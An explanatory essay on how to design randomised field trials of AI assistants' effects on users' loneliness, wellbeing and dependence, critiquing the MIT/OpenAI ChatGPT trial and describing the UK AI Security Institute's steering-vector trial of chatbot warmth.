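# Designing field trials of how AI assistants affect their users' wellbeing and social lives

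## What a field trial of an AI assistant has to find out

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use for writing, looking things up, planning, coding and sometimes talking about themselves. A field trial of an assistant is an experiment in which researchers change who uses it, or how, and measure what happens to people as they go on with their ordinary lives. Psychosocial outcomes concern a person's mood, loneliness, dependence on the assistant or relations with other people. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a persona to befriend, and mental health apps, which deliver some form of therapy, are separate products, and findings about them may not hold for assistants.

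A field trial has to find out whether ordinary use of an assistant changes people's loneliness, wellbeing or social connection. The effect could plausibly be good or bad. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an assistant may save people time, some of which they could spend with friends, or may replace the colleague or relative they would otherwise have asked for help. Both effects are possible even if nobody treats the assistant as a friend.

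### Why surveys of users do not settle it

The obvious approach is to ask people how much they use AI and how they feel. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) did this with 20,847 people in spring 2025 in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. About one respondent in ten used AI daily, and their odds of at least moderate depression (a score of 10 or more) were about 30% higher. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar characteristics, daily users scored about one point higher than people who never used AI.

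Perlis and colleagues write that their data fit three explanations equally well: AI use makes people depressed, depressed people turn to AI more, or something else, such as losing a job, leads to both. There is some evidence that people's circumstances do affect how they use AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that, among 1,131 surveyed users of Character.AI, people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship. A comparison of companionship users with other users would therefore show that the first group was less connected even if the app had no effect. People's circumstances may matter less for an assistant they use for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet than for a companion app like Character.AI, but a survey can't show how much less.

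Statistical adjustment helps up to a point. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), Perlis and the same colleagues analysed earlier waves of their survey as if they came from a trial, weighting frequent and infrequent users to make the groups comparable and following both over time. Frequent users ended 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 than infrequent users (95% confidence interval 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher), so the analysis found no effect. Perlis and colleagues concluded that the earlier survey findings "may have arisen from confounding", meaning other differences between users and non-users (quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*).

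This result is more believable than the first, but it is not final. Weighting can only balance characteristics that the survey recorded, and only 16.3% of the original respondents came back for the follow-up. The interval also includes a rise of half a point, about half the gap in the cross-sectional survey.

### Randomisation, comparison groups and the effect to be estimated

Randomisation prevents the sorting problem at the start of a trial. Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 of 600 ChatGPT users to stop using it for two weeks. Both groups will have roughly equal numbers of recently divorced people, night-shift workers and people with a history of depression. They will also be roughly balanced on traits that nobody thought to ask about. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. But the groups can stop being alike during the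 trial if lonely people drop out of one faster than the other.

Researchers measure an assistant's effect against a comparison group, and what that group does instead determines what the trial tests. The same assistant may look good compared with nothing, poor compared with a weekly phone call to a friend, and no different from last year's model. If every participant uses an assistant, researchers can't easily separate its effect from other changes during the trial. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), every participant used the chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

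Some participants also don't do what their group is supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues assigned 306 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks. Of the 263 who filled in the final questionnaire of that period, 214 had complied fully. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people did what the researchers asked, so it includes the other 49. Leaving them out usually makes the estimate worse, because people who did not fully comply probably differ from the rest, perhaps in how much they rely on ChatGPT, and similar people would remain in the comparison group.

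The original analysis of a trial of anturane, a heart drug, excluded some of the patients. When a reanalysis put them back, the drug's benefit was no longer statistically significant, as Merrick Zwarenstein, who designs clinical trials, recounts in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*.

Even "intention-to-treat" can mean two things. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical trials of the same online programme for depression. One team stops measuring people who quit and estimates their missing results with a model based on those who continued, so its result describes what would happen if nobody quit. The other team measures everybody at eight weeks, including those who quit, so its result describes the programme as people really use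 it. Both teams include every randomised participant, so both can call their analysis intention-to-treat.

The remedy is to write down the estimand, the exact effect that the trial sets out to estimate. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) lists five parts: the population, the treatments being compared, the outcome and its timing, the summary measure (such as a difference in means), and a rule for handling intercurrent events. Intercurrent events are things that happen after randomisation and change what the outcome means. In a chatbot trial, they would include participants giving up the assistant or switching to a rival product, and the company replacing the model halfway through.

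A usable estimand might be the difference in mean loneliness at six months between adults offered a free subscription to an assistant and adults not offered one, among people who do not yet use an assistant weekly and regardless of what either group goes on to use. Estimating what the difference would be if everyone offered the subscription used it daily requires different data and much stronger assumptions. Heinrich and colleagues argue that when users choose how much they use an intervention, the effect of giving them access is more plausible to estimate. This argument is stronger for assistants than for online therapy, because an assistant has no course of modules to complete and so no obvious standard of full use.

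Trials measure effects with different questionnaires, so researchers make the results comparable by dividing them by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD. In Fang and colleagues' study, participants' loneliness at the start averaged 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with an SD of 0.77, so a change of 0.10 SD would be about 0.08 points. The score averages the answers to eight statements, so the group's average would fall by that much if about six in ten people each moved one step on one statement. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter across a population.

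The choice of SD also matters, so Heinrich and colleagues want trials to state it. A trial that recruited only lonely people might have an SD of 0.5, and the same 0.08 points would then be 0.15 SD.

### What the questionnaires measure

The usual measure of loneliness is the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. Fang and colleagues used the eight-item short form, in which respondents rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" and "People are around me but not with me" apply to them. *The neurocognitive impact of loneliness and social networks on social adaptation* lists all eight items. Two of them, on finding companionship when one wants it and on being outgoing, are scored in reverse. In the original validation, scores on the short form correlated at 0.91 with those on the 20-item version, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*. A three-item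 version for large surveys correlates at 0.82, as *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* notes.

The Lubben Social Network Scale mostly counts social contacts, whereas loneliness is a feeling people can have even when they live with others. In the scale's six-item version, respondents give the number of relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, the number they can talk to about private matters and the number they could call on for help, then give the same three numbers for friends. Each answer is scored from 0 to 5. Because the score is based on monthly contact, it should change slowly. Zhao and colleagues found it 0.10 SD higher after two weeks without AI, which more likely reflects a change in how supported people felt than new friendships.

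The World Health Organization's WHO-5 questionnaire measures general wellbeing. Respondents rate how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days held things that interested them. Researchers add the five ratings and multiply by four to get a score from 0 to 100. All five statements are positive, so the WHO-5 can detect differences among people who are doing reasonably well, most of whom would score low on a depression questionnaire.

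Measures of emotional dependence and problematic use are newer to this field and harder to use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, emotional dependence meant distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive, compulsive use with bad consequences for the rest of life. People who do not use a chatbot cannot sensibly answer questions about either, so these scales can compare two kinds of use but not use with non-use. Fang and colleagues took their first reading after a week of chatting, when part of any effect may already have occurred. Scores also cluster near the lowest possible value of 1. That first reading averaged 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use. Such a low average can hide a few participants with serious problems, so a trial should report how many participants score high as well as the mean.

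### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) argued in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* that most medical trials muddled two purposes. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment has an effect under controlled conditions, while a pragmatic trial tests what it does in ordinary use. Their example was a cancer treatment in which patients take a sensitising drug for 30 days before radiotherapy. An explanatory trial would test whether the drug makes radiotherapy work better, so the comparison group should also wait 30 days for radiotherapy, leaving the drug as the only difference. A pragmatic trial would test which treatment doctors should give, so the comparison group should start radiotherapy at once, because patients not taking the drug would have no reason to wait.

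The same choice arises in chatbot trials. Suppose a company wants to know whether a warmer tone makes its users less lonely. An explanatory trial would hold both groups to the same number of minutes a day, so that only the tone differs. A pragmatic trial would give one group the warm version and the other the plain version, and let people use them as much as they like. If people then talk to the warm version for twice as long and see less of their friends, those changes count as part of the warmer tone's effect.

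In Schwartz and Lellouch's pragmatic trial, participants may also know what they are getting, since real patients know too. Applying this to trials of AI assistants without care would be an overreach.

Someone who gives up ChatGPT for a study may expect to feel better and answer the study's questions accordingly, and that expectation isn't part of ordinary use.

Zwarenstein's article for the James Lind Library compares two trials, both published in 1986, of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug given after heart attacks. The more explanatory trial, ISAM, enrolled about 1,700 patients in specialist hospitals under strict entry rules and found no significant difference in deaths. The more pragmatic one, GISSI, enrolled 11,806 patients in over 90% of Italy's coronary care units with almost no entry rules. It found that streptokinase reduced deaths within 21 days from 13% to 10.7%, a result doctors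 could use. Much of the difference between the two findings came from GISSI's larger size, which its simple procedures made feasible.

Few trials sit wholly at one end. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015), in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, break the design into nine domains, and trial teams score each from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). Their examples are medical. For a chatbot trial the choices might look like this:

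| Domain | More explanatory choice | More pragmatic choice |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Lonely adults who have shown in a test week that they will chat daily | Anyone likely to use the assistant, including people in therapy and older people |
| Recruitment | Paid volunteers from a survey panel | An invitation to people as they sign up for the product |
| Setting | A research website in one country | The ordinary app on people's own devices, in several countries |
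| Organisation | Researchers train participants and staff a help desk | Participants get only the help that the company gives every customer |
| Flexibility of delivery | One fixed model, set topics, set session times | Any model, mode or topic in the product, updates included |
| Flexibility of adherence | A daily minimum, with reminders and removal for missed days | No minimum, and freedom to ignore the assistant |
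| Follow-up | Daily questionnaires | A few short questionnaires, with usage taken from logs |
| Primary outcome | Feelings towards the chatbot straight after a session | Loneliness or time with friends, months later |
| Primary analysis | Only participants who met the daily minimum | Everyone, as assigned |

Some domains are hard to apply to chatbots. In medicine a doctor delivers the treatment and a patient adheres to it, while a chatbot user does both at once. It seems cleanest to treat the topic and the model as delivery and the minutes of use as adherence. Follow-up is also a problem because administrative records don't capture loneliness as they do deaths, so researchers have to ask participants about it. Asking every evening how many people a participant spoke to that day may itself prompt them to call someone. Loudon and colleagues still count a single questionnaire at the end as pragmatic,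 since it is unlikely to change behaviour during the trial.

The tool also assumes that one group receives usual care. But a growing share of people already use an assistant in their usual lives, and Zhao and colleagues expect trials that introduce assistants to new users to become harder to run as non-users become scarcer.

### Three limits that recur

Many chatbot trials have required participants to use the chatbot, assigned the topics of conversation, and ended within about a month. Each choice simplifies the experiment but prevents it from answering one question.

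A trial that requires participants to use the assistant for a minimum time each day can measure how a daily conversation affects people who agreed to have one. It can't show whether and how much people would use the assistant if they were free to choose, who would stop after a week, or how the amount they chose would affect them. A conversation that someone has to complete for payment may also feel like homework, and could do less good, or less harm, than one the person wanted.

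A short trial can't show whether an effect will grow, fade or reverse. An assistant's novelty takes weeks to wear off, and friendships take months or years to lapse. In the two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between the groups in daily social contact was still widening, so its eventual size is unknown.

A trial that assigns conversation topics leaves open how people's own mix of conversations affects them. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Very few users would choose to discuss a personal matter every day, as a participant in such a trial may have to. But the 1.9% is an average over messages, and some people may send many personal ones, so a trial of personal conversations can still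 be informative about that minority.

An explanatory trial is still the right choice when ordinary use would obscure the cause being studied. For example, a company deciding how to build its voice mode may need to know whether voice causes more dependence than text. People who choose voice differ from people who type, and they may also talk for longer, so the company needs a trial that assigns the mode and controls other conditions. Zwarenstein describes a case from the 1780s, when Franz Mesmer proposed an open comparison of his "animal magnetism" with orthodox medicine. His patients might well have felt better, but the French royal commission wanted to know whether the magnetism existed, so it ran a blinded test instead and found no evidence that it did.

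Controlling how much participants use the assistant also makes a null result easier to interpret. If a pragmatic trial offers people an assistant and finds no change in loneliness, the assistant may be harmless, or the participants may hardly have used it. A trial that ensures regular use can rule out the second explanation, at least for the kind of use and the number of weeks it covered.

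## The MIT and OpenAI trial: required daily use and assigned topics

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI made mostly explanatory choices. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, assigned each person to type or talk, and gave about two thirds of them a type of topic. This allowed a fair comparison of voice with text, and of personal with impersonal conversation. Participants could choose how long to continue after the five minutes. The trial's best-known result, that heavier users were lonelier at the end, is based on the amount of use they chose.

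### Nine kinds of daily conversation

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a neutral, uninflected voice, or talk to a more expressive "engaging" voice. They created the two voices by giving the model different written instructions, so the voices may have differed in content as well as sound. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of tone from those of personality or content.

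The trial also randomly assigned each participant one of three conversation types: personal, non-personal or open-ended. Crossing the modes with the types gives nine groups of roughly 109 people. In this factorial design, everyone counts in two comparisons. For example, someone who typed about personal matters helps to compare text with voice and personal topics with other topics. Each mode therefore has about 327 people, which makes comparisons between modes much more precise than comparisons between single groups.

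Participants came from CloudResearch, an online panel of paid volunteers, and received $100 for completing the study. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, which comes to about two and a half hours over four weeks. Individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes a day. The results don't cover people who talk to ChatGPT for an hour every evening, because no participant averaged even half an hour a day.

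All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare different ways of chatting with it, but not using it with not using it at all. If every version of the chatbot made people lonelier by the same amount, comparing the versions would show no difference.

### How far the topics were from ordinary use

One personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for in life. One non-personal prompt was a suggestion to discuss how historical events shaped modern technology. Few people open ChatGPT for either purpose, though both prompts are reasonable ways to start a five-minute conversation.

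*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), the analysis of 1.1 million conversations cited in the previous section, found that about two thirds of writing requests were for editing, translating or criticising text the user had supplied, and that about a tenth of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. Participants in the trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or a little over 300 each. If they had chatted as ordinary users do, about six of each person's messages would have concerned relationships or personal reflection, but the personal groups were assigned such topics every day.

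*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, reports that emotional conversation was also rare in OpenAI's automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions.

The non-personal groups probably came closer to ordinary use in their topics than in their purpose. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a cover letter wants the letter, and gets it sooner than they would alone or without having to ask a friend. Zhao and colleagues expect assistants to affect people's social lives in these two ways, by saving time and by replacing help from others. An assigned discussion about the history of technology takes five minutes and doesn't replace anyone's help. The trial therefore tested the effects of having a conversation with ChatGPT much more than the effects of getting help from it, though getting help may matter more for most users.

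The open-ended groups could talk about anything, so their conversations were the most natural in the trial. Fang and colleagues compared the other two conversation types with this one. This comparison suits a pragmatic question, such as what would happen if a company nudged its users towards personal topics. It is a weaker test of whether personal conversation has an effect at all, because people in the open-ended groups could have personal conversations too. Comparing the personal groups directly with the non-personal ones would test that better.

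Participants also had to keep to one mode, text or voice, for the whole month, whereas ordinary users can switch from voice to text when other people might overhear. Fang and colleagues found more emotional content in the text conversations than in the spoken ones, and suggest that this may be because typing is more discreet. They did not record where or when people used the chatbot, so they could not check this explanation.

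### Two versions of the results

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several differences between the conditions. Among people with the same amount of use, those using text had worse outcomes than those using voice. Voice's advantage shrank as daily use rose, and among heavy users, those with the neutral voice had the worst outcomes. Compared with people who had open-ended conversations, those who had personal ones were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent, and those who had non-personal ones were more dependent, especially if they were heavy users.

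In the much simpler revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions on any of the four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

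Both versions describe the same 981 people and the same four weeks, so the change must come from the analysis. The abstract does not attribute it to any particular step. One notable feature of the first analysis is that its main models adjusted for each person's average daily use and let the apparent effect of voice or topic vary with that use. Its findings therefore compared people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, which is different from the comparison set up by the random assignment.

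The first version also made many comparisons, which raised the risk of false positives. It compared two voices with text, and two conversation types with the open-ended one, on four outcomes. That makes 16 comparisons, even before allowing the effects to vary with use. If no condition had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the 16 would have a p-value below the usual 5% threshold about 56% of the time. The outcomes are related, so the true figure would be somewhat different, but a scattered pattern of small differences would still appear fairly often if the conditions had no effect.

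The simpler result is the one to rely on. It is a null result, but a somewhat informative one, because Fang and colleagues found that people and the chatbot behaved differently across conditions. The assignment changed the conversations, but no clear change in people's lives followed.

If people's loneliness at the start and end of the trial correlated at 0.8, a comparison of two modes with about 327 people in each would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 SD. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, two weeks without AI changed loneliness by 0.10 SD. The MIT and OpenAI trial therefore makes large differences between voice and text unlikely over a month of light use, but it could easily have missed a difference of the size that other trials have found between using and not using AI.

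### Why the link with use is not a dose-response curve

The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is the finding that remained after the revision. It looks like a dose-response curve, in which more of a drug produces more of its effect. Fortune reported the first version under a headline suggesting that ChatGPT might be making frequent users lonelier. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint summary was more careful, describing the links with extended use and several personal factors as "correlations, while not causal".

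The researchers assigned the mode and the topic at random, but each person decided how many minutes to spend. As evidence about the effect of minutes, the trial is therefore no better than a survey of 981 people with good usage records. An invented example shows how minutes can correlate with an outcome even when use has no effect on it.

In a hypothetical trial like this one, 900 people all start with a loneliness score of 2.2 on the scale from 1 to 4, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. During the trial, 300 of them have a bad month because, for example, a partner leaves or a job ends. They have more free time and more worries, so they chat for eight minutes a day, and their loneliness rises to 2.6. The other 600 have an ordinary month, chat for four minutes a day and finish at 2.0.

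Average use is 5.3 minutes a day, close to the real trial's figure, and average loneliness is still 2.2. But a line fitted to the results rises by 0.6 points between four minutes and eight, or 0.15 points for every extra minute a day. Cutting the heavy users back to four minutes would not make them less lonely, because their partners would still be gone, but a researcher who took the slope as causal would predict that their loneliness would fall to 2.0.

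Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't help in the example, because everyone started at the same score and the trouble came later. In a real trial, starting scores differ, and adjustment removes much of that difference. But a single questionnaire measures loneliness with some error, so a person who is lonelier than their first score indicates may both use the chatbot more and score higher at the end.

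The slope can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that each daily minute of chatting *lowers* loneliness by 0.05 points. The people having an ordinary month would then finish at 1.8 instead of 2.0, and those having a bad month at 2.2 instead of 2.6. The heavy users would have benefited most from the chatbot but would still be lonelier than the light users, so the slope would be positive, at 0.10 points per minute.

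*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month study of social chatbot use, found that feeling less socially connected predicted later increases in use. This suggests that people's social lives do drive their use in this way. Heavy use may still be harmful, because harm from long use would produce the same slope, and the MIT and OpenAI trial can't distinguish between the two explanations.

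What a company should do depends partly on whether long use causes loneliness or loneliness causes long use. Fang and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that it may be worth investigating a chatbot that becomes more emotionally distant as someone's use rises and encourages them to see other people. The distance could help if long use causes loneliness, but if loneliness causes long use, the chatbot would turn colder towards people just as they became lonelier. Encouraging them to see other people seems sensible in either case.

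The same difficulty affects the trial's findings about what the chatbot said. Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers to label the conversations and found that, at average levels of use, warmer and more empathetic replies were associated with more loneliness. But a chatbot responds with empathy when a user describes a misfortune, so the misfortune could explain both the replies and the loneliness. The researchers call for further work on whether certain users engage with chatbots differently.

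### The people who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial begun in the 1960s, is a famous example of how misleading a dose can be when patients choose it themselves. It tested several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, including clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol. After five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate had died, against 20.9% of those assigned to a placebo, so the drug made little or no difference to survival.

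The investigators then looked at how faithfully the men had taken their capsules, and published the result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. In both groups, men who took at least 80% of their capsules were less likely to have died than men who took fewer. The death rates were 15.0% and 24.6% in the clofibrate group, and the gap was larger in the placebo group, at 15.1% and 28.3%. Without the placebo group, the clofibrate figures would have suggested that the drug saved lives if patients took enough of it.

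Capsules with no active ingredient can't have prevented that many deaths, so the men who took them regularly must have differed from the men who did not. They may also have smoked less and exercised more, or some of the others may have stopped taking capsules because they were already getting sicker. The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, but this only narrowed the gap in death rates to 16.4% against 25.8%.

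In 2016 Murray and Hernán reanalysed the data with newer methods that also accounted for changes in the men's health during the trial, and most of the gap disappeared. They could do this because the men had attended regular clinic visits for years, and doctors had recorded their symptoms, tests and treatments each time. A similar analysis of a chatbot trial would need repeated measurements of whatever leads people to chat more, such as quarrels, free evenings, illness and low mood, taken before their use changed. Four weeks of usage logs and a few questionnaires provide little of this information.

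The placebo example also suggests that minutes of use measured different things above and below five minutes a day in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants below five minutes fell short of what they had agreed to do, so their minutes partly reflect how conscientious they were or how chaotic their lives had become. Participants above five minutes did more than anyone had asked, so their minutes reflect how much they wanted to talk, or how much they had to talk about. Differences below five minutes would tend to make more use look healthy, as happened with the capsules, while differences above it could make more use look unhealthy. A single straight line through all the participants mixes the two, and the few people who averaged 15 or 25 minutes strongly affect its slope.

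### Comparing the conditions at equal use

Adjusting for minutes of use can create a difference in outcomes between voice and text where there was none. The adjustment may seem to make the comparison fairer, because average use differed between the conditions in the real trial and a difference in outcomes might only reflect the time people spent.

In another version of the invented trial, the researchers randomly assign half the people to text and half to an engaging voice. The voice is enjoyable, so everyone who gets it talks for four minutes longer than they would have typed. As before, neither the mode nor the minutes affect loneliness.

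| | Text: minutes a day | Text: final loneliness | Voice: minutes a day | Voice: final loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month (two thirds of people) | 4 | 2.0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Bad month (one third of people) | 8 | 2.6 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Whole group | 5.3 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 2.2 |

Comparing the whole groups correctly shows no difference in loneliness. But among people who used the chatbot for eight minutes a day, those in the text group are having a bad month and score 2.6, while those in the voice group are having an ordinary month and score 2.0. Comparing only these people makes voice appear to reduce loneliness by 0.6 points, a large effect, when it actually does nothing. A regression that adjusts for minutes of use makes the same comparison implicitly and gives the same wrong answer.

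Randomisation gave the two groups equal shares of people having a bad month. Matching the groups on how long they chatted afterwards, which depended on both the mode and the month, made those shares unequal. Statisticians call this collider bias. In a real trial it could run in either direction, depending on which condition led people to chat for longer and why. If voice drew people into longer conversations, the bias would produce a finding like the first version's, that text did worse than voice at equal use. That doesn't prove the finding was an error, but it is a good reason to prefer comparing the groups as assigned.

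Adjusting for minutes also leaves out any effect the voice has by keeping people talking longer, which a pragmatic trial would count. Researchers may still have good reason to measure the voice's effect apart from the extra time. They should then control the time during the trial, for example by ending every session after five minutes in both groups. People having a bad month would then be equally common in each group at the same number of minutes. The MIT and OpenAI trial set a five-minute minimum but no maximum.

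Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, which raises a similar problem because they adjusted people's final scores for their initial ones. Suppose the engaging voice raised dependence by 0.2 points in the first week and had no further effect. The voice group would then score 0.2 points higher at both the first and last measurements. Adjusting for the first would remove much of the effect, or all of it if the measurements were precise, and the trial would appear to show that the voice had little or no effect on dependence.

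The researchers could have asked participants who already used ChatGPT about dependence before assigning anyone to a group. For people new to chatbots, the safest analysis is to compare the groups' final scores without adjusting for scores from the first week. The result is somewhat less precise, but it includes any effect that appeared in that week.

A trial like this one should therefore report how long people talked to each version, and how many talked for very long, as outcomes alongside loneliness and the other measures. To learn how the time itself affects people, researchers have to assign it. Randomly assigning voice or text can't isolate that effect, even though it changed how long people talked, because it also changed the conversations themselves. The UK AI Security Institute took a similarly direct approach when it randomised how much of a particular trait people received.

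## The UK AI Security Institute trial: assigning the dose at random

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, avoided the problem of self-chosen doses by setting the dose themselves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and intimate. All participants were scheduled to have one conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, 20 in all.

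The trial varied a trait that Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences, gradually reveals things about itself and shows a personal interest in the user. In this trial, "dose" mainly means how relationship-seeking a participant's chatbot was.

### How a steering vector sets the level

The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to give it written instructions, as Fang and colleagues did for their two voices. But the dose is then hard to measure, because nobody knows whether "be fairly friendly" produces half as much friendliness as "be very friendly". Participants can also change their own dose, for example by asking the chatbot to stop joking. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the model's internal calculations.

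A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before producing the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. Adding a suitable vector makes the model's replies show more of a trait, and subtracting it makes them show less.

To find their vector, the researchers had several language models write example conversations with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved. If someone had just found a job, for instance, the relationship-seeking reply might express delight and recall first-day nerves, while the reserved one might offer congratulations and ask what help the person needs. The researchers then trained the vector on about 16,000 such pairs, without changing the model itself, so that adding the vector would make the relationship-seeking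 reply more likely and subtracting it would make the reserved reply more likely.

The trial used Llama-3.1-70B. Meta publishes this model's weights, so outsiders can change its activations. Steering changes the activations at layer 31 from *h* to *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and the multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model as Meta released it.

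In automated tests, each unit of λ raised the model's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Graded written instructions raised the score by 1.83 points per equivalent step in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.78 in GPT-4o. The three results come from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it does show that instructions can be a weak and uneven way to deliver a dose.

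### Checking the dose on people

A larger λ does not guarantee more of the trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a smaller Llama model towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate and being agreeable. As they increased the strength, the behaviour typically became more pronounced and then less so, while the replies became steadily less coherent and less relevant to the question. Their vectors came from a simpler method, so the strengths at which this happened don't carry over to the trial, but the risk does. If people in a trial liked the middle dose best, the strongest version might have been too warm for them, or it might just have written badly.

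Kirk and colleagues therefore ran a calibration study with 297 people before the trial. Participants read conversations produced at different strengths, had a live conversation with the chatbot, and rated it on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend. They also rated how coherent, clear and grammatical it was. The study tested strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The researchers saw signs of deterioration at both ends, so they limited the trial to strengths from −1 to 1. Within that range, perceived relationship-seeking rose almost linearly with strength, and coherence did not rise or fall significantly.

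A test for a straight-line trend would miss a chatbot that became slightly less coherent at both ends of the range. Kirk and colleagues also fitted a curve, and describe the loss of coherence as minimal. Poor writing is therefore unlikely to explain the trial's results, though it may have contributed slightly at the extremes.

### Topic and memory

The trial also randomised the subject of the conversations and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier ones. Half the participants talked about emotional and personal matters and half debated UK policy. Each day they picked from a menu of 25 topics, which covered health, careers and relationships for the first group and current affairs for the second. The chatbot had a memory for half the participants. GPT-4o summarised each of their conversations, and the researchers added the summaries to the chatbot's instructions.

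Five levels of relationship-seeking, two kinds of topic and two memory conditions make 20 groups of about 100 people. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, every comparison includes everyone, so there are about 400 people at each level of relationship-seeking and about 1,000 with each kind of topic. But each main result is an average over the other conditions. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking, for example, combines people discussing their marriages with people arguing about the NHS. If relationship-seeking affected only the first group, the average would be half the size of the effect in that group.

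The political conversations were also an odd control condition. The chatbot had instructions to argue for one side, so participants were debating it. The questionnaires differed too. The emotional group rated their satisfaction with the personal matter they had chosen, and their control over it, before and after each conversation, while the political group rated their support for a policy. So the assigned topic also determined whether participants had to assess their own problems twice a day.

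### Two meanings of dose

Dose can also mean the number of conversations. Kirk and colleagues studied this with a second trial of 1,506 people from the same online panel, who had one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers again randomised relationship-seeking and topic within the trial, but they did not randomise people between the two trials. Comparing one session with 20 therefore gives much weaker evidence than comparing levels of relationship-seeking.

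| Comparison | How the groups came about | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer and colder versions | Random assignment | The effect of warmth on people who chat every weekday |
| The gap between versions at session 1 and at session 20 | Random assignment, with the same people followed | How that effect changes with repeated use |
| One version's ratings at session 1 and at session 20 | No comparison group | A trend, which boredom with the study could also produce |
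| One session and 20 sessions | Two separate trials | A suggestion about repeated use, which differences between the two sets of people could also explain |

People who sign up for a month of daily tasks may, for example, have more free time or be more curious about AI than people who sign up for one session. Besides having more conversations, participants in the month-long trial answered questions every day, and every Friday the researchers sent them reading material, which was NHS health information for the emotional group and news coverage for the political group. The questions or the reading could have changed how they felt.

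A better design would recruit everyone for a month-long study and then randomly assign each person one session or 20, with the same questionnaires and reading material for both groups. The one-session group would then be a valid comparison for repeated use.

### A curved response

Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation on scales from 0 to 100. On average over the month, they found the two warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the two cold ones. They did not find the warm versions more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3).

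Ratings of the chatbot's appeal peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve with terms for λ, λ² and λ³. The first coefficient was positive and the other two were negative, so the curve climbs, flattens and turns down. Most measures of attachment to the chatbot followed a similar curve.

Because the researchers assigned the level of warmth at random, this curve is far more trustworthy than the slope between minutes of use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. But the levels were half a unit apart, so the exact peak is unknown. The best dose might be 0.3 or 0.7.

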